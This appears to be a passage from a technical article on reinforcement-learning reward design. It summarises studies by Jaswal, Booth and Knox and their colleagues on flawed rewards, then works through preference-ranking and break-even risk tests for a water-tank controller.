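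Jaswal and colleagues retrained the best design for each task with ten new random seeds, because the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to overstate how well a design works. The agents succeeded 99% of the time on two grid-world tasks, 85% on a harder one, 48% when a four-legged robot had to recover from pushes, and 45% when a robot arm had to follow a moving target. The arm's design had scored 67% during the search. The search was also unreliable on the hardest grid task, where two of five attempts found good designs and the other three stayed below 10%.

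Designing the observations mattered as much as designing the reward. When the model could change only the reward, success fell to 1% on the hardest grid task but rose to 70% on the arm.

The designer still has to supply the measure of success, and a high success rate can hide a faulty reward. In the easiest task, the agent has 80 steps to pick up an object. The generated reward gives 10 for the pickup and 1 for every step the agent spends facing the object. This seems to favor waiting, although Jaswal and colleagues say it preserves the correct best policy. If the pickup ends the episode, an agent that faces the object and picks it up at once gets 10, while one that faces it for 20 steps first gets about 26, with their discount factor of 0.99. The best policy is then to wait until the last moment. Both agents count as successful, so a 99% success rate doesn't distinguish them, and the paper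 doesn't report how long the trained agents waited.

### Experts make the same mistake

Rewarding the agent for facing the object treats the reward as a judgement of each state on its own, but the learner adds the rewards up. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience make this mistake. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

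The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of participants still submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for thirst alone and 0.3 for hunger alone. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of states. When describing their approach, 83% of participants mentioned weighing up how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

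Trial and error didn't reliably catch these mistakes, and Booth and colleagues say it also led 15 of 22 participants to overfit their reward. They mean that each of these participants had tried and dropped a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they kept. This test is harsh, since a participant may have had good reason to prefer the reward that suited their own algorithm.

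Their computer experiments are more convincing. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed the true task during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, though this also changes the objective, so some reordering is legitimate. Changing only the learning rate, which doesn't change the objective, gave 0.11. How well a reward works in one training setup may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work in another.

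### Ranking a few runs by hand

A designer can find some faults in a reward before any training by writing down several runs, ranking them by preference and calculating each one's return. If ranking the runs by return gives a different order, the reward is wrong, whichever algorithm the designer plans to use.

Knox and colleagues tried this on nine published driving rewards with two simple runs, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone involved would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The researchers left out discounting, which most of the papers used in training, so the order could differ under some of the actual training objectives.

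Here is the same test for the water tank, with a setpoint of 10, runs of up to 100 steps and γ = 0.99. The exact run holds the level at 10, and the offset run holds an error of 0.15. In the oscillating run, the error alternates between 0.4 and 0. In the overflowing run, the level climbs by 3 per step until it reaches 20. Most engineers would probably rank them in that order. Each reward is tested with the tank's penalty of 100 and termination at the limit, and the reciprocal reward uses λ = 0.01.

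| Run | Error-band reward | Reciprocal reward | Negative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 634 | 6,340 | 0 |
| Offset | −63 | 396 | −9.5 |
| Oscillating | 284 | 3,232 | −12.7 |
| Overflowing | −101 | −96 | −124 |

All three rewards rank the exact run first and the overflow last. But the band and reciprocal rewards both score the oscillating run far above the offset one, and only the absolute error matches the ranking made by hand. If the offset and swings were small enough to fit inside the band, the first three runs would tie under the band reward. Ties are worth checking because they mean the reward does not reflect a difference that the designer ranked.

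Passing the test proves little, since it covers only the runs the designer thought of. The designer can repeat the test after training. If the controller behaves oddly, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of its run with that of an edited copy without the odd behaviour. If the copy has the lower return, the reward probably encourages that behaviour.

### How much risk a reward accepts

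Ranking shows that an overflow comes last but not how hard the controller should try to avoid one. For that, the designer can compare a safe run with a gamble between a good run and a bad one. The two have the same expected return when the chance of the bad run is

$$x = \frac{G_{\text{good}} - G_{\text{safe}}}{G_{\text{good}} - G_{\text{bad}}}$$

where each G is a return. Below this risk the gamble pays, and above it the safe run does.

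For the driving rewards, Knox and colleagues used a completed trip as the good run, the crash as the bad one and the parked car as the safe one. They converted the result into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old before leaving the parking space became worthwhile. The most cautious of them would have accepted about 4,700 times as many crashes as their estimate for that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

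With a realistic crash penalty, the car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest preventing this by starting training from a competent policy, or by raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

For the tank, the exact run is the good outcome, the overflow is the bad one and the steady offset is the safe one. The middle column shows the break-even risk of overflowing, and the last column shows the penalty that would lower that break-even risk to 1%.

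| Reward | Break-even risk with a penalty of 100 | Penalty for a break-even risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Error band | 95% | 71,000 |
| Reciprocal, λ = 0.01 | 92% | 606,000 |
| Negative absolute error | 7.6% | 950 |

With the error band, a controller that overflowed the tank on nine runs out of ten would still have a higher expected return than one that safely held the level 0.15 from its setpoint. The reciprocal reward needs a penalty more than 600 times as large as the absolute-error reward does, because it gives so much reward for removing the last bit of error. A critic would be hard to train with a penalty of 606,000 alongside rewards that never exceed 100. An engineer who wants that reward and a 1% risk would do better to set a separate limit on overflows or to filter the controller's commands before they reach the pump.
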